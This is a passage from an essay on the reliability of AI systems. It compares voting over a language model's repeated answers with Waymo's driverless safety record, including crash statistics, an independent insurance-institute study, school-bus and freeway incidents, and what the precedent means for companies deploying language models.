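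Repeated answers from one model are even more alike than answers from different models, so the stepwise voting described earlier removes random errors but not systematic ones. A deployer is likely to gain more by pairing a model with something that fails in different ways, such as a database lookup, an ordinary program or a person who has not yet seen the model's answer.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

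Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, shows that a system built largely on machine learning can reach very low rates of serious failure. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 57 over the same distance. Measured per mile, Waymo has about eight nines of reliability and human drivers have 6.7. Because there were only about three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

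Waymo's total distance almost equals the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But that calculation requires a record without deaths and a system that does not change, and Waymo's total covers many software versions. Waymo also drove most of these miles after opening its service to the public, so the record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's view that test driving cannot provide the evidence in advance. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, rather than using crash data.

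An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the difference was smaller on its broader measure. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted.

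A system with a very low average failure rate can still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. By the 3/n rule, how much that record shows depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since then, and few school buses run in summer. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

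Waymo's record is good evidence against the claim that learned systems can never be reliable enough for dangerous work. It does not show that making models larger would be enough to reach that reliability, because Waymo also restricts where its cars drive, combines several kinds of sensor and fixes particular failures one by one, much like the "march of nines" that Karpathy described.

Companies that deploy language models are also in a weaker position than Waymo, which has spent years on one task, controls its own software updates and usually finds out when one of its cars crashes. A company that buys access to a general model may use it for dozens of tasks, each of which needs its own evidence. Its supplier can change the model at any time, and a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for months. Waymo's precedent is most useful for narrow, high-volume work such as refunds, where a company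 can restrict what the model does, see most failures and collect thousands of comparable trials.
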